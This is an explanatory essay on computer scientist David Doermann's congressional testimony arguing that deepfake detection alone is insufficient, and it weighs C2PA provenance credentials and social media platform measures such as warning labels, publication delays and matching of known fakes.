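# David Doermann's proposals against synthetic media beyond technical detection

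## Why Doermann says detection is not enough

David Doermann is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who works on software that analyses documents, images and video. According to his university biography, he was on the research faculty of the University of Maryland from 1993 to 2018. He spent the last four of those years on a temporary appointment at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds national security research. There he started Media Forensics (MediFor), a programme to build software that detects altered images and video. He testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019 and to a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee on 8 November 2023. Both times he said that tools for spotting fakes would not be enough. He also wanted public education, action from social media platforms and, in 2023, legislation. Other witnesses were the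 main advocates of signed records of a file's origin, such as those of the C2PA standard.

The widest term in Doermann's testimony is manipulated media, which covers any recording that someone has altered after capture, by hand or with AI. The narrower term, deepfake, means media that AI has made or altered to show a person doing or saying something they did not. The doctored video of Nancy Pelosi that drew millions of views shortly before the 2019 hearing was manipulated media but not a deepfake, because its maker edited it crudely by hand. Detection means examining a finished file for signs that software generated it or somebody altered it. A false alarm is a genuine item that a detector marks as fake.

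A detector's false alarms do extra damage because they give wrongdoers evidence when they dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Danielle Citron, a law professor who testified alongside Doermann in 2019, and Bobby Chesney coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the benefit wrongdoers gain from such denials. Citron's example, in the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), was Donald Trump's denial of the "Access Hollywood" tape. Doermann's *Statement for the Record* (2019) described the same danger without the phrase, warning of "a serious threat to democracy" if the public came to believe anyone who calls a recording false until somebody proves it true.

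### MediFor and its starting date

Sources disagree on when MediFor began. Doermann dated it to 2014 at the second hearing, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). *Integrating Science with Service* (2018), a profile from his Maryland institute, UMIACS, gives about 2013, which is before he joined DARPA in April 2014, according to his staff page there, *Dr. David Doermann*. *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, from the trade outlet Biometric Update, gives 2016.

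The contracting record supports the later date. HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015) shows that DARPA posted its call for proposals on 29 September 2015, with a deadline of 24 November. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested the research teams' software, released the programme's kickoff dataset in 2016, according to its *Open Media Forensics Challenge*. Funded research therefore began around 2016, and 2014 is probably when Doermann took up the idea.

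By mid-2018 Doermann was overseeing 13 organisations, each with its own way of testing images. One algorithm checked whether the lighting on faces was consistent, and another compared the directions of shadows. UMIACS counted more than 100 such algorithms. They could process tens of thousands of images and produce a report, but Doermann was already saying that the challenge was to handle millions.

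### The argument

Doermann's first argument is that forgers can learn to evade detectors. Detectors look for traces of how a fake was made, such as an inconsistent shadow or an odd statistical pattern in the pixels. In 2019 he said that some tools could identify deepfakes reliably, but only because the people developing deepfake technology had concentrated on fooling the eye and had not yet tried to cover their traces. He expected that to change, in part because the methods that create fakes can also remove these traces. For example, a generative adversarial network, the technique behind many early deepfakes, trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fakes, the other tries to tell them from real examples, and the first improves until the second can no longer separate the two. Anyone with a copy of a detector can, in principle, use it as the second network.

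This is awkward for MediFor because it published its research openly. A committee member asked whether such algorithms should be open, and Doermann answered that adversaries would learn anyway and that ordinary users needed the tools. DARPA has since come to share some of his pessimism. Biometric Update quotes a budget document in which the agency calls "purely statistical detection methods" insufficient, and MediFor's successor, Semantic Forensics, also looks for errors of meaning.

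Platforms compress uploads to save space, which discards fine detail, including many of the traces that detection relies on. Doermann told the 2019 committee that a low-resolution copy of a video can lose much of its trace evidence, including its camera fingerprint, the pattern that ties a recording to the device that made it. Later tests support him. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that plain JPEG compression could significantly reduce performance. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated sharing video clips on social media and found that the share of fakes recognised by five set-ups of specially trained AI models fell from 46.0 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

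Volume is another obstacle. Doermann said in 2019 that he could tell "with high confidence" whether a particular video was fake, and that this would take 15 or 20 minutes with the right hardware. "The problem is doing it at scale," he said. At 15 minutes each, a hypothetical 100 million uploads a day would take 25 million machine-hours to check, or more than a million machines running day and night. Cheaper hardware and quicker first checks could reduce the machine time or its cost. Errors are harder to get rid of, as the arithmetic below shows.

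Doermann's last reason is that the public has stopped caring whether its news is true. He wrote in 2019 that high-profile fakes kept circulating after others had thoroughly discredited them, often among people who were not sharing them as entertainment. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI and another witness that day, similarly assumed that only a tiny minority of those who saw the Pelosi video would ever learn that it was doctored. Neither offered data. If they are right, exposing fakes achieves little, even with a perfect detector. The argument is weaker against removing them, since a platform that finds and deletes a fake stops the sharing whether or not the sharers care that it is false.

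### From 2019 to 2023

At the first hearing, Doermann still had hopes for automated detection. He said platforms should apply it "at the front end of the distribution pipeline" because checking questionable items after the fact was not enough. Each image or video would then come with a report before any reviewer asked for one, and with a warning label where needed.

By November 2023 Doermann had stopped presenting detection as the main defence. Representative Eric Burlison asked him whether AI could identify a video as a deepfake. "Not reliably enough," Doermann replied, and put the figure at "85 percent maybe". He added that every time researchers release a tool, adversaries can use AI to cover up the evidence it looks for, so detecting fakes and pulling them down "is no longer a solution". WHYY's *Fake babies, real horror* (2023) quotes the remark as "no longer the solution", which fits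 the rest of his testimony better.

Doermann still supported detection research in 2023, but he expected less from it than he had in 2019. In *Statement for the Record*, Doermann (2023) told Congress that efforts to build better detection tools "need continued support", and he still expected technology companies to detect deepfakes on their own sites. He was already somewhat pessimistic in 2019, when he called the contest with forgers a race that "may never be won". In 2023 he said that, as far as the harm was concerned, it was one "we will likely never win".

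### False alarms at platform scale

Doermann said in 2023 that even an algorithm that works 99.9 per cent of the time would make false alarms "almost prohibitive" at the volumes the major services handle. He gave no volumes, but invented figures show why. Suppose again that a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, and that 10,000 of them are fake. A detector that is right 99.9 per cent of the time on both real and fake uploads catches 9,990 fakes. It also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the 99,990,000 genuine uploads, or 99,990, so about ten of every eleven flagged uploads are genuine.

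At 85 per cent the detector catches 8,500 fakes and raises about 15 million false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,800 is right. (Doermann did not say whether his 85 per cent applied to fakes, to genuine items or to both; the sum assumes both.)

The outcome depends heavily on how rare fakes are. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. His figure covers what people view rather than what they upload, so it does not translate directly, but it is useful as an opposite extreme.

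| Fakes among 100 million uploads | Detector is right | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 9,990 | 99,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 8,500 | 14,998,500 | 0.06% |
| 50 million | 99.9% | 49,950,000 | 50,000 | 99.9% |
| 50 million | 85% | 42,500,000 | 7,500,000 | 85% |

When fakes are that common, most flags are correct. But the 85 per cent detector would still mark 7.5 million genuine uploads as fake every day, and each mistake could help someone deny that a real recording is genuine.

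The calculation also depends on everyone agreeing what a fake is. Doermann told the 2019 committee that everything people put online has been modified in some way, even if only by a crop or a colour adjustment. Adding a flower to a picture and replacing someone's face are both edits. A tool that correctly flags a holiday photograph as edited can still raise what its owner would call a false alarm.

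### Detectors on shared media

Published tests suggest that 85 per cent was, if anything, slightly too high. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) is a collection of video, audio and images that users of social media, or of the free checking service TrueMedia.org, had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-manipulated. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that the best commercial detector reached 82 per cent accuracy on this collection, and three open-source models between 61 and 69 per cent. Castaneda and colleagues then tuned one of the simple open methods better and got 81 per cent. Poor tuning therefore explains some of the gap between open and commercial detectors, but 81 per cent is still far below what the arithmetic above requires.

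A newer test on video had bleaker results. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, assembled 10,000 clips, about 70 per cent of them AI-made or AI-edited and the rest genuine. Just over half of the source videos came from the team's own YouTube collection of crime, disaster, surveillance and war footage, where a convincing fake could do serious harm. Some genuine clips had optical faults that can look AI-generated, such as an autofocus that keeps searching. The researchers measured how six services, including TikTok, WhatsApp and X, compress real uploads. They then ran 18 detectors on the clips after putting each one through 1 to 20 simulated rounds of that compression.

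Each detector's threshold was set so that it raised false alarms on 1 per cent of genuine clips. At that setting, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1 per cent of the fakes.

The researchers also measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine clip, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In a separate trial, WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five re-encodings. Another detector, Skyra-RL, had dropped from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression because the generators and subject matter were unfamiliar. This complicates Doermann's account of forgers who study detectors and hide the signs of forgery, because a new generator can defeat an old detector even when nobody is trying to evade it.

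The test is limited because it simulated compression, though carefully, and used only detectors that anyone can download and run. Closed commercial systems may do better. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) cites two evaluations of a commercial detector from Hive Moderation, which scored 98 per cent on 630 artworks and 100 per cent on 200 images. Those results are impressive, but the sets were small. Half of the 200 images were human-made, and finding no false alarms among 100 images is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 3 per cent, which would mean 3 million false alarms a day on the hypothetical platform.

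### Ranking for human review

A platform can use a detector's score to decide what its staff review first, rather than act on every flag automatically. A false alarm then takes up a reviewer's time, but nobody is accused. DARPA intended MediFor to be used this way, and it produced a numerical measure of integrity for filtering and prioritising media, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. Doermann proposed something similar in 2019, when he suggested giving Facebook's reviewers, who he believed numbered 30,000, an automatic report on each item before they looked at it.

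This answers Doermann's objection for the 99.9 per cent detector, because its 110,000 daily flags come to fewer than four per reviewer, a manageable load. With the 85 per cent detector, each reviewer would have to check 500 flags a day.

Existing detectors bring the problem back in another form, by missing most fakes. If WaveRep performed on the invented platform as it did for Liu and colleagues, its top-scoring items would include about a million genuine uploads, or some 33 per reviewer, and 1,410 of the 10,000 fakes. Reviewers could manage that load, but they would never see the other 8,590 fakes. D3, which had the highest AUC at 0.69, does worse. At the 1 per cent setting it caught 1.3 per cent of fakes, about as many as random selection would. AUC averages performance over the whole list, so it is a poor guide to the top, which is the only part reviewers see.

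Reviewers would also have to recognise a fake when they saw one. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, who were right 54.7 per cent of the time. Calling every clip fake would have scored 54.5 per cent, and the specialists did no better than the students. Professional reviewers can also investigate an image or clip. Doermann told the 2019 committee that he had doubted a surreal photograph of a storm in Maryland until a reverse image search showed that it was real and that the storm had happened close to his home.

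Checks of that kind take time, so it matters what gets checked, and that choice need not depend on a detector's score. Clint Watts, another of the 2019 witnesses, proposed sending a post to human reviewers when its shares suddenly spike. Reviewers would then have far fewer posts to check and, if Farid is right about widely viewed content, fakes would be common among them.

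## Provenance, authentication and the C2PA standard

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what people did to it. A camera or an editing program can write that record as the work happens, so nobody has to work it out from the finished file. Doermann asked Congress for something close to this in 2019. The closest equivalent today is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group founded in 2021, but he does not appear to have endorsed it publicly.

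### What Doermann asked for

In 2019 Representative Will Hurd asked whether analysing files in bulk could lead to "real authentication", with a green checkmark on each picture or video. Doermann disliked the word "authentication", since everything online has been edited. He preferred to say that things "have been modified", and to think of modification as a scale. Adding a flower to a picture is far from replacing a face on that scale, and a checkmark cannot show the difference.

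How much a change matters also depends on what the picture is for. According to the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, Doermann said that an FBI image loses its credibility in court if the agency has changed even one pixel, but that in an investigation the agency can still believe and learn from very compressed, grainy surveillance footage. He therefore wanted a report of exactly what somebody had done to an item, which he called a big part of MediFor. Hurd took this to mean that users would have to decide for themselves whether the image was credible, and Doermann agreed.

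Representative Joaquin Castro asked Doermann where a fake should be checked on its path from its creator through social media to the press. Doermann answered that people at every level needed to see "the attribution of this information, how it progressed", because people can take something innocent and use it to send a different message. He imagined a button beside every post or text message that would gather what was known about a video, including its source. Later in the hearing he suggested attaching this information in advance, so that nobody would have to search for it.

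MediFor tried to reconstruct a file's history from traces left in it. Doermann did not propose that cameras or editing programs should record this history and sign it, and he did not mention provenance, watermarks or signatures in either of his written statements to Congress. He came closest in 2023, just after Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells software for signing pictures, had described C2PA to the committee. Doermann said that technology companies should develop policies to detect and mitigate "this type of content, including what we were hearing today". He may have meant Ibrahim's technology, or only the abuses that members had been describing.

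### Signing at capture

Other witnesses proposed signing recordings as the camera makes them. In 2019 Clint Watts urged the government to work with companies on digital signatures that would record the date, time and physical origin of content. He was thinking of rumours like those of 2016, when Russian state-sponsored propaganda suggested there was trouble around Incirlik Air Base in Turkey. He said the United States should be able to turn on its cameras there and show that nothing was happening. Representative Jim Himes objected that a forger could fake the camera feed too. Watts replied that this was why the footage needed a signature that news agencies could check.

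In 2023 Ibrahim described a working product based on this idea. Truepic's software cryptographically binds the time, date and location to a picture as the phone takes it. He called this a "proactive measure", in contrast to detection, which comes after the fact. Truepic and Microsoft had used the software in Ukraine to help partners of the American aid agency USAID document damage to cultural heritage and infrastructure. Ibrahim, a former diplomat, told the House Oversight Committee that at the UN Security Council he had seen governments dismiss real images from conflict zones as fakes.

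Ibrahim was selling a product, but he was right that detection handles this problem badly. When a detector finds nothing wrong with a picture, the picture may be genuine or it may be a skilled forgery. A signature is more useful against the liar's dividend because it is positive evidence of where the picture came from.

### How a Content Credential works

C2PA calls its signed records Content Credentials. The simplest case is a photograph from a camera that supports the standard, an example from C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*.

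The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. Two are required: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a link that ties the record to this file. Others can give the camera model, the time and place, any use of AI, or a thumbnail of the image.

A hash links the C2PA record to its file. It is a short number that a mathematical function computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, one of the functions C2PA allows, has about 10^77 possible results. Changing one pixel gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Viewing software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record.

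A forger could alter the picture and replace its hash, so the camera bundles the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but a forger cannot produce it without the private key.

The viewer still needs to know whose key it is. As with a secure website, this is shown by a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. The signer is normally the device or program rather than the photographer. C2PA publishes a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts. A timestamp from a trusted service can show that the file was signed before the certificate expired.

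When someone edits a picture, a program that supports the standard checks the camera's credential, stores it as an "ingredient" of the new file, lists its own actions, computes a new hash and signs the result. A picture assembled from several others carries a branching record of its sources. The link to the original picture is the weakest part of this record, because the new file does not usually contain that picture and later viewers cannot recompute its hash. They have to rely on the editing program's record that the hash matched, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer.

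The credential is normally stored in data attached to the image, which a website can strip out. The maker can prepare for that by storing a copy of the credential online and hiding a watermark in the image that leads back to it. Without a watermark, software can try content matching, which recognises a copy of the image by a compact signature computed from its content. These matches are approximate, so C2PA (2025) recommends that users review them by eye. Recovery is optional, and there is no central store of credentials to search.

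### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows which device, program or organisation signed a file and that the file has not changed since. C2PA states explicitly that provenance data cannot establish whether the scene is what it appears to be.

If a newspaper crops a signed photograph of a protest in a program that supports the standard, the crop changes the hash, but the program records the edit and signs the new version. Viewers can then see that a camera took the picture and an editor cropped it. They can't tell whether the crop was fair, because it might have removed a distracting lamp post or the man who threw the first bottle. A thumbnail of the original, if the camera made one and nobody has removed it, would help them judge this more than the hash and signatures would.

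If a reader then takes a screenshot of the photograph, the phone creates a new file with no credential, so there is no signature to check even if the screenshot is faithful. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* presents watermarks and content matching as the remedy. These may well lead back to the newspaper's signed original, which the reader can compare with the screenshot. They can't certify the screenshot itself, because its hash is different and somebody may have altered it along the way.

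A photograph of a screen is a harder case for the standard. If someone displays a deepfake on a good monitor and photographs it with a signing camera, the hash matches, the certificate is valid, and the camera did take the picture. *RealSeal* (2024), a paper that proposes a rival method, lists this among the weaknesses of C2PA, along with altered cameras and misplaced trust in whoever adds the data. A credential offers no protection against this deception unless it includes data that can distinguish a flat screen from a real scene, such as the depth information that some Sony cameras record for this purpose.

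The most common deception may not involve forgery. If someone posts a genuine photograph of a flood in one country with a caption placing it in another, the photograph's credential remains valid because the caption is outside the signed file. If the credential includes the date and place, an attentive reader can tell that the caption is false. This information would also have helped Doermann check the Maryland storm picture, which he suspected had been taken in the Midwest years earlier. But photographers can leave out the location, and many have good reasons to do so.

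### Forged marks

Doermann expressed doubts about marking in 2023, when Representative William Timmons suggested requiring a time, date and location stamp on AI-made video. Doermann replied that the people doing harm would not follow the rule, and that enforcing it meant forcing individuals to mark their content. Timmons then asked whether AI could find and delete videos that lacked the data. Doermann said it could, but that people could forge the data, and even camera fingerprints.

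This objection applies more strongly to ordinary metadata and camera fingerprints than to C2PA. Anyone can type a false date into an unsigned file, and a forger with enough pictures from one camera can estimate its fingerprint and add it to a fake. A digital signature depends on a secret key that never appears in the pictures, so collecting more pictures does not help a forger.

But a forger who can't copy a camera's signature may be able to get the camera to sign an image it didn't take. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for signing photographs, after a user found that one of its cameras would sign an image from another source as its own. The fault was in the camera's software, and exploiting it didn't require breaking the cryptography.

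Revocation signals that viewing software should stop trusting a certificate, but software that rejects every picture signed with that certificate also rejects the honest ones. If it accepts pictures signed before the revocation, it also accepts any forgeries from that period. C2PA now runs a conformance programme that sets security requirements for products and records each product's security level in its certificate, which should make such faults rarer. Doermann's advice to "be careful about what we rely on" still applies, though people now have to rely on the camera's maker.

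### Adoption and the platforms

Support for the standard has grown quickly among companies that make cameras and AI generators. Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach them to photographs taken with the phone's own camera app. By September 2025 C2PA counted more than 300 member organisations and individuals, and in December it extended the specification to live video. ChatGPT's images also carry a signed credential. When a user uploads one to LinkedIn, the site reads the credential and displays a small "cr" symbol that opens the image's history, according to GetReal Security's *Today's Fight Against Malicious Digital Media*.

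LinkedIn's treatment of those images is not typical. C2PA itself says that platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt credentials, often by resizing a picture. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was not real. The test used only one video, but a credential that seven of eight platforms don't show is of little use to viewers.

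People who make fakes can also choose tools that add no credentials. Ibrahim told the 2023 committee that Truepic had worked with Hugging Face, a site that hosts freely available AI models, so that anyone could add credentials to the output of open-source models. That helps people who want to be open about using AI. But Doermann pointed out at the same hearing that anyone could already download the technology to a laptop. A person who runs a model at home can leave the credentials out.

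### Unsigned footage

Although forgers can avoid credentials, treating every upload without them as suspect would, for now, be a very bad way to detect fakes. Timmons proposed a similar test in 2023, reasoning that a video without the usual phone metadata could be presumed malicious. In the earlier example, 10,000 of 100 million daily uploads are fake. If no fake has a credential but half of the genuine uploads do, flagging everything unsigned would catch all the fakes but also flag 49,995,000 genuine uploads, so only about one flag in 5,000 would be right. The rule would produce as few false alarms as Doermann's 99.9 per cent detector only if 99.9 per cent of genuine uploads arrived with their credentials intact.

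The mistakes would affect some sources more than others. A witness with an old phone, or one who receives footage through an app that strips metadata, would have no credentials to show, while a government press office would have a full set of signatures. C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system in which people automatically trust unsigned media less. Yet in its explainer, it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, and readers may not consider the explanation that follows. If they came to disbelieve all unsigned media, the standard would help create the situation Doermann feared in 2019, in which a recording is presumed false until proven true.

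A missing signature does mean something in a narrower use. If the public knows that an army or election office signs everything it publishes, an unsigned video in its name deserves suspicion. Ibrahim recommended that government authenticate its own communications, as did the part of Watts's plan that dealt with the Incirlik rumours. Privacy is hardly a concern here because the signer wants to be identified.

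### Privacy

Provenance systems pose a serious privacy risk to private individuals. Sam Gregory, director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, supported provenance at the 2023 hearing but warned that governments could misuse it for surveillance and to stifle free speech. Representative Burlison asked him how to authenticate content without creating a surveillance state. Gregory proposed recording how people made a piece of media but not who made it. Viewers should be able to learn that AI altered part of a video, for instance, without learning which political satirist was responsible. He wanted systems to collect no personally identifiable information by default and thought provenance should be optional for media made without AI.

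C2PA replies that its core standard does not deal with the identity of people or organisations, which only optional extensions add. It also strongly encourages companies to let creators control what goes into a credential. In one of its examples, a human rights group receives signed footage of police violence and removes information about the person who filmed it, using an editing program that keeps the record valid.

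This meets much of Gregory's objection, but the companies that build the products are only encouraged, not required, to follow it. A credential without a name can still identify someone, because the exact time and place of a recording, which Watts and Ibrahim both wanted to capture, may be enough to pick out the only person who was there. Removing those details protects the person filming but makes a false caption harder to expose, and no technical standard can make that choice for everyone. The online stores used for recovery are another privacy risk, because their operators set their own privacy policies and some lookup methods involve sending them the picture.

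Gregory added that for non-consensual sexual deepfakes, it often does not matter whether the image is real. A signed record that an AI program made the image does little to help the woman it depicts.

### C2PA and Doermann's position

C2PA comes close to providing the report on edits that Doermann described to Hurd. It lists the changes people made to a picture and leaves the viewer to judge them, rather than giving a pass or fail. The specification also roughly matches his scale by separating "editorial" changes, which alter meaning or intent, from technical ones such as resizing. It does not rank an edit to a flower against an edit to a face, though a viewer with the edit history and a thumbnail of the original often could. In Doermann's courtroom example, one changed pixel was enough to ruin an image, and C2PA's hash is equally strict. The grainy surveillance video he mentioned would probably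 have no credential, so investigators would have to judge it as they do now.

Doermann's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. The C2PA standard is voluntary, and the forgers he worried about in 2023 have no reason to adopt it. Even if every forger ignores it, the standard is worth having because it can give honest people a way to prove where their pictures came from. It would also make it harder to fake an entire event with images from several angles and video that seems to come from different devices, a scenario he feared at DARPA. The forger would need valid signatures from several cameras, unless the audience did not expect signatures.

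C2PA helps least with Doermann's request to see how an item "progressed". A credential can trace a picture through every program that supports the standard, from the camera to the newspaper's website, but not through reposts and new captions, where Doermann thought an innocent item could become misleading.

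## What he asks of social media platforms

Doermann told the House Intelligence Committee that platforms should check uploads before they spread, put warnings on fakes that stay up, delay publication by a few seconds, and share signatures of known fakes with each other. In May 2019, three weeks before he testified, someone had slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to about three quarters of its normal speed so that she sounded drunk. It drew millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and limited its spread after independent fact-checkers judged it fake.

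### Checks before publication

Checking every upload in advance takes a lot of computing power, and Doermann admitted that many of the tools were still in research labs. Detectors would also miss most new fakes if they performed as they did in Liu and colleagues' tests. A deepfake detector would have found nothing in the Pelosi video, which was edited by hand. A tool that looked for changes of speed might have caught it, but might also have flagged harmless slow-motion clips such as sports replays.

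Platforms largely cannot check private messages for synthetic media. Citron told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose face somebody put into a sex video in 2018. Ayyub says the video reached millions of phones. Some people shared it on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that its servers cannot inspect them.

Even a correct early flag achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it, and in two cases Meta had roughly the early warning Doermann wanted but did not use it. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, describes the first case in its ruling *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). A video posted to Facebook in June 2025 claimed to show the Israeli city of Haifa in ruins, "live now". Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers the same day and six users reported it, but nobody reviewed it, and it collected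 more than 700,000 views. The Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* describes the second case, on Instagram. A system that looks for harmful posts likely to go viral picked out a sexualised video of a woman the day after it appeared, but Meta did not prioritise it for human review.

### Matching known fakes

Doermann compared the sharing of signatures to the way security firms share data on malware. Once one company identifies a fake, it passes the fake's signature to the others, which compare it with their own uploads. PDQ, Meta's open-source tool for photographs, reduces each picture to a 256-bit signature and treats two pictures as probable copies if their signatures differ by no more than about 31 bits. The comparison takes a fraction of a second. Watts argued for doing this jointly because people who make fakes will post them on whichever platform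 has the weakest rules and let them spread from there.

Matching can't catch a fake the first time it appears, and it can miss altered copies. The news agency AFP had already found that a video almost identical to the Haifa one was false. The Oversight Board thought Meta's matching might have been too narrow to connect the two, perhaps because someone had added text to the picture. Meta could loosen the match, but that would also catch more innocent material, such as a news report that shows the clip to debunk it. Malware is easier to deal with because a virus is harmful whoever sends it.

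Meta keeps a bank of images it has removed so that it can block new copies, but Neowin's *Meta should improve safety mechanisms for the victims of explicit AI deepfakes* reports that Meta relied on press coverage to decide which images to add. That helps celebrities much more than private individuals, whose cases rarely make the news.

In 2023 Doermann suggested to the House Oversight Committee that platforms match parts of an image. He said that in a typical face-swapped pornographic video the body is real footage and only the face is fake, so platforms should search for the face and check that the person had consented. In October 2025 YouTube began offering creators a similar tool, which looks for their faces in other people's uploads. It can find a fake that nobody has reported, but only for people who have enrolled and given YouTube a scan of their face.

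### A delay of 7 or 15 seconds

Doermann saw no reason why posts had to appear instantly, since broadcasters delay live programmes by 7 or 15 seconds. But he also estimated that analysing one video takes 15 to 20 minutes, so a 15-second delay would leave time only to look up a signature, read a Content Credential or run a quick first check.

The comparison with broadcasting is also weak because a producer with a delay button watches only one programme. On the hypothetical platform with 100 million uploads a day, a 15-second hold would keep about 17,000 posts waiting at any moment. If Facebook's 30,000 reviewers worked in three equal shifts, the 10,000 on duty would have a few seconds to judge each post. A 20-minute hold would allow a proper analysis, given more than a million machines, but it would also delay every eyewitness video of a fire or a shooting by 20 minutes.

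Watts suggested instead reviewing only posts that spike, such as one shared 4,000 times in 10 minutes. If sharing continued at that rate, a 20-minute review begun then would end after another 8,000 shares. In his example, sharing speeds up to 16,000 shares over 15 minutes, and at that pace the review, though thorough, would end after about 21,000 more.

A platform can reduce this damage by limiting a post's reach while it investigates. Watts wanted suspect posts kept out of news feeds, and Meta already does something like this outside the United States, where some of its systems demote a flagged post until a fact-checker has seen it. Holding back only suspect posts until they are checked seems better than Doermann's proposal to hold back every post, which would be too brief for an investigation. A short hold on every post would still be useful for blocking copies of known fakes, which need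 no investigation.

But fakes that hurt one person may never spike. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerns a deepfake of a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. The album that contained it had about 5,000 views and just over ten shares, far too few for Watts's rule. The councillor reported the video herself, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the case reached the Board. The Board now wants Meta to prioritise reported AI content, according to Bell (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. Reports from victims would catch many of the fakes that a spike rule misses.

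### Warnings and friction

A platform can only put a warning on an item it knows or suspects is fake, so fakes that get past detection, matching and reviewers carry no warning. Warnings that do appear have a moderate effect. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent and sharing of them by 24.7 per cent. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 per cent.

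Those experiments used news headlines, and video may be harder to disregard. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who had seen a warning still relied on the confession when judging the person, including some who accepted that the video was fake.

Labels can also make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because people may assume that somebody has checked them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without labels, people would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. When the researchers labelled some of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent for those but rose to 36.2 per cent for the unlabelled ones.

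On these numbers, labels reduce the overall sharing of fakes only if a platform labels about a third of them. The best detector in Liu and colleagues' study caught 14.1 per cent. If a platform labelled only that share, overall sharing would rise from 29.8 to about 33 per cent. The real result would probably be better, since people who rarely see a label have less reason to infer anything from its absence. Still, Doermann's request for warnings depends more on good detection than it seems to. Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as true, but a platform would struggle to verify enough genuine posts to do the same.

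Adding friction before people share can work without any detection. In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help reduce the sharing of false news* (2020), Fazio asked some of her 501 participants to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false before they said whether they would share it. This made them less willing to share false headlines but no less willing to share true ones. TikTok tested a milder version on real users. When fact-checkers could not verify a video, it added a warning banner and asked people who tried to share the video whether they were sure. TikTok reported in 2021 that shares fell by 24 per cent and likes by 7 per cent.

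### Meta's labels and its Oversight Board

Meta's current labels partly meet Doermann's request. Meta automatically adds an "AI Info" label only to still images whose metadata shows that AI made them. For video and audio, it relies mainly on uploaders to disclose the use of AI, as YouTube and TikTok also require for realistic content, but uploaders who want to deceive people have an obvious reason not to. Meta also has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for altered media that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter. Only its in-house policy teams can apply them, after a human review that seldom happens. None of the three labels automatically reduces a post's reach, though people who try to reshare a labelled post may see a pop-up.

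Meta announced in January 2025 that it was replacing its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. It therefore no longer has the American fact-checkers that Facebook relied on in 2019 when it labelled and demoted the Pelosi video.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that the Haifa video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, and it made seven recommendations. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. Meta replied on 8 May, and Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, summarised the answers for the Board in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

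| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Find dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners to flag it | Says its existing processes do this |
| Show users Content Credentials wherever they are available | Partly implemented |
| Invest in stronger detection tools | Partly implemented |
| Attach provenance data and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
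| Apply the two high-risk labels much more often | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| Publish the penalties for not disclosing AI use | Assessing whether it is feasible |

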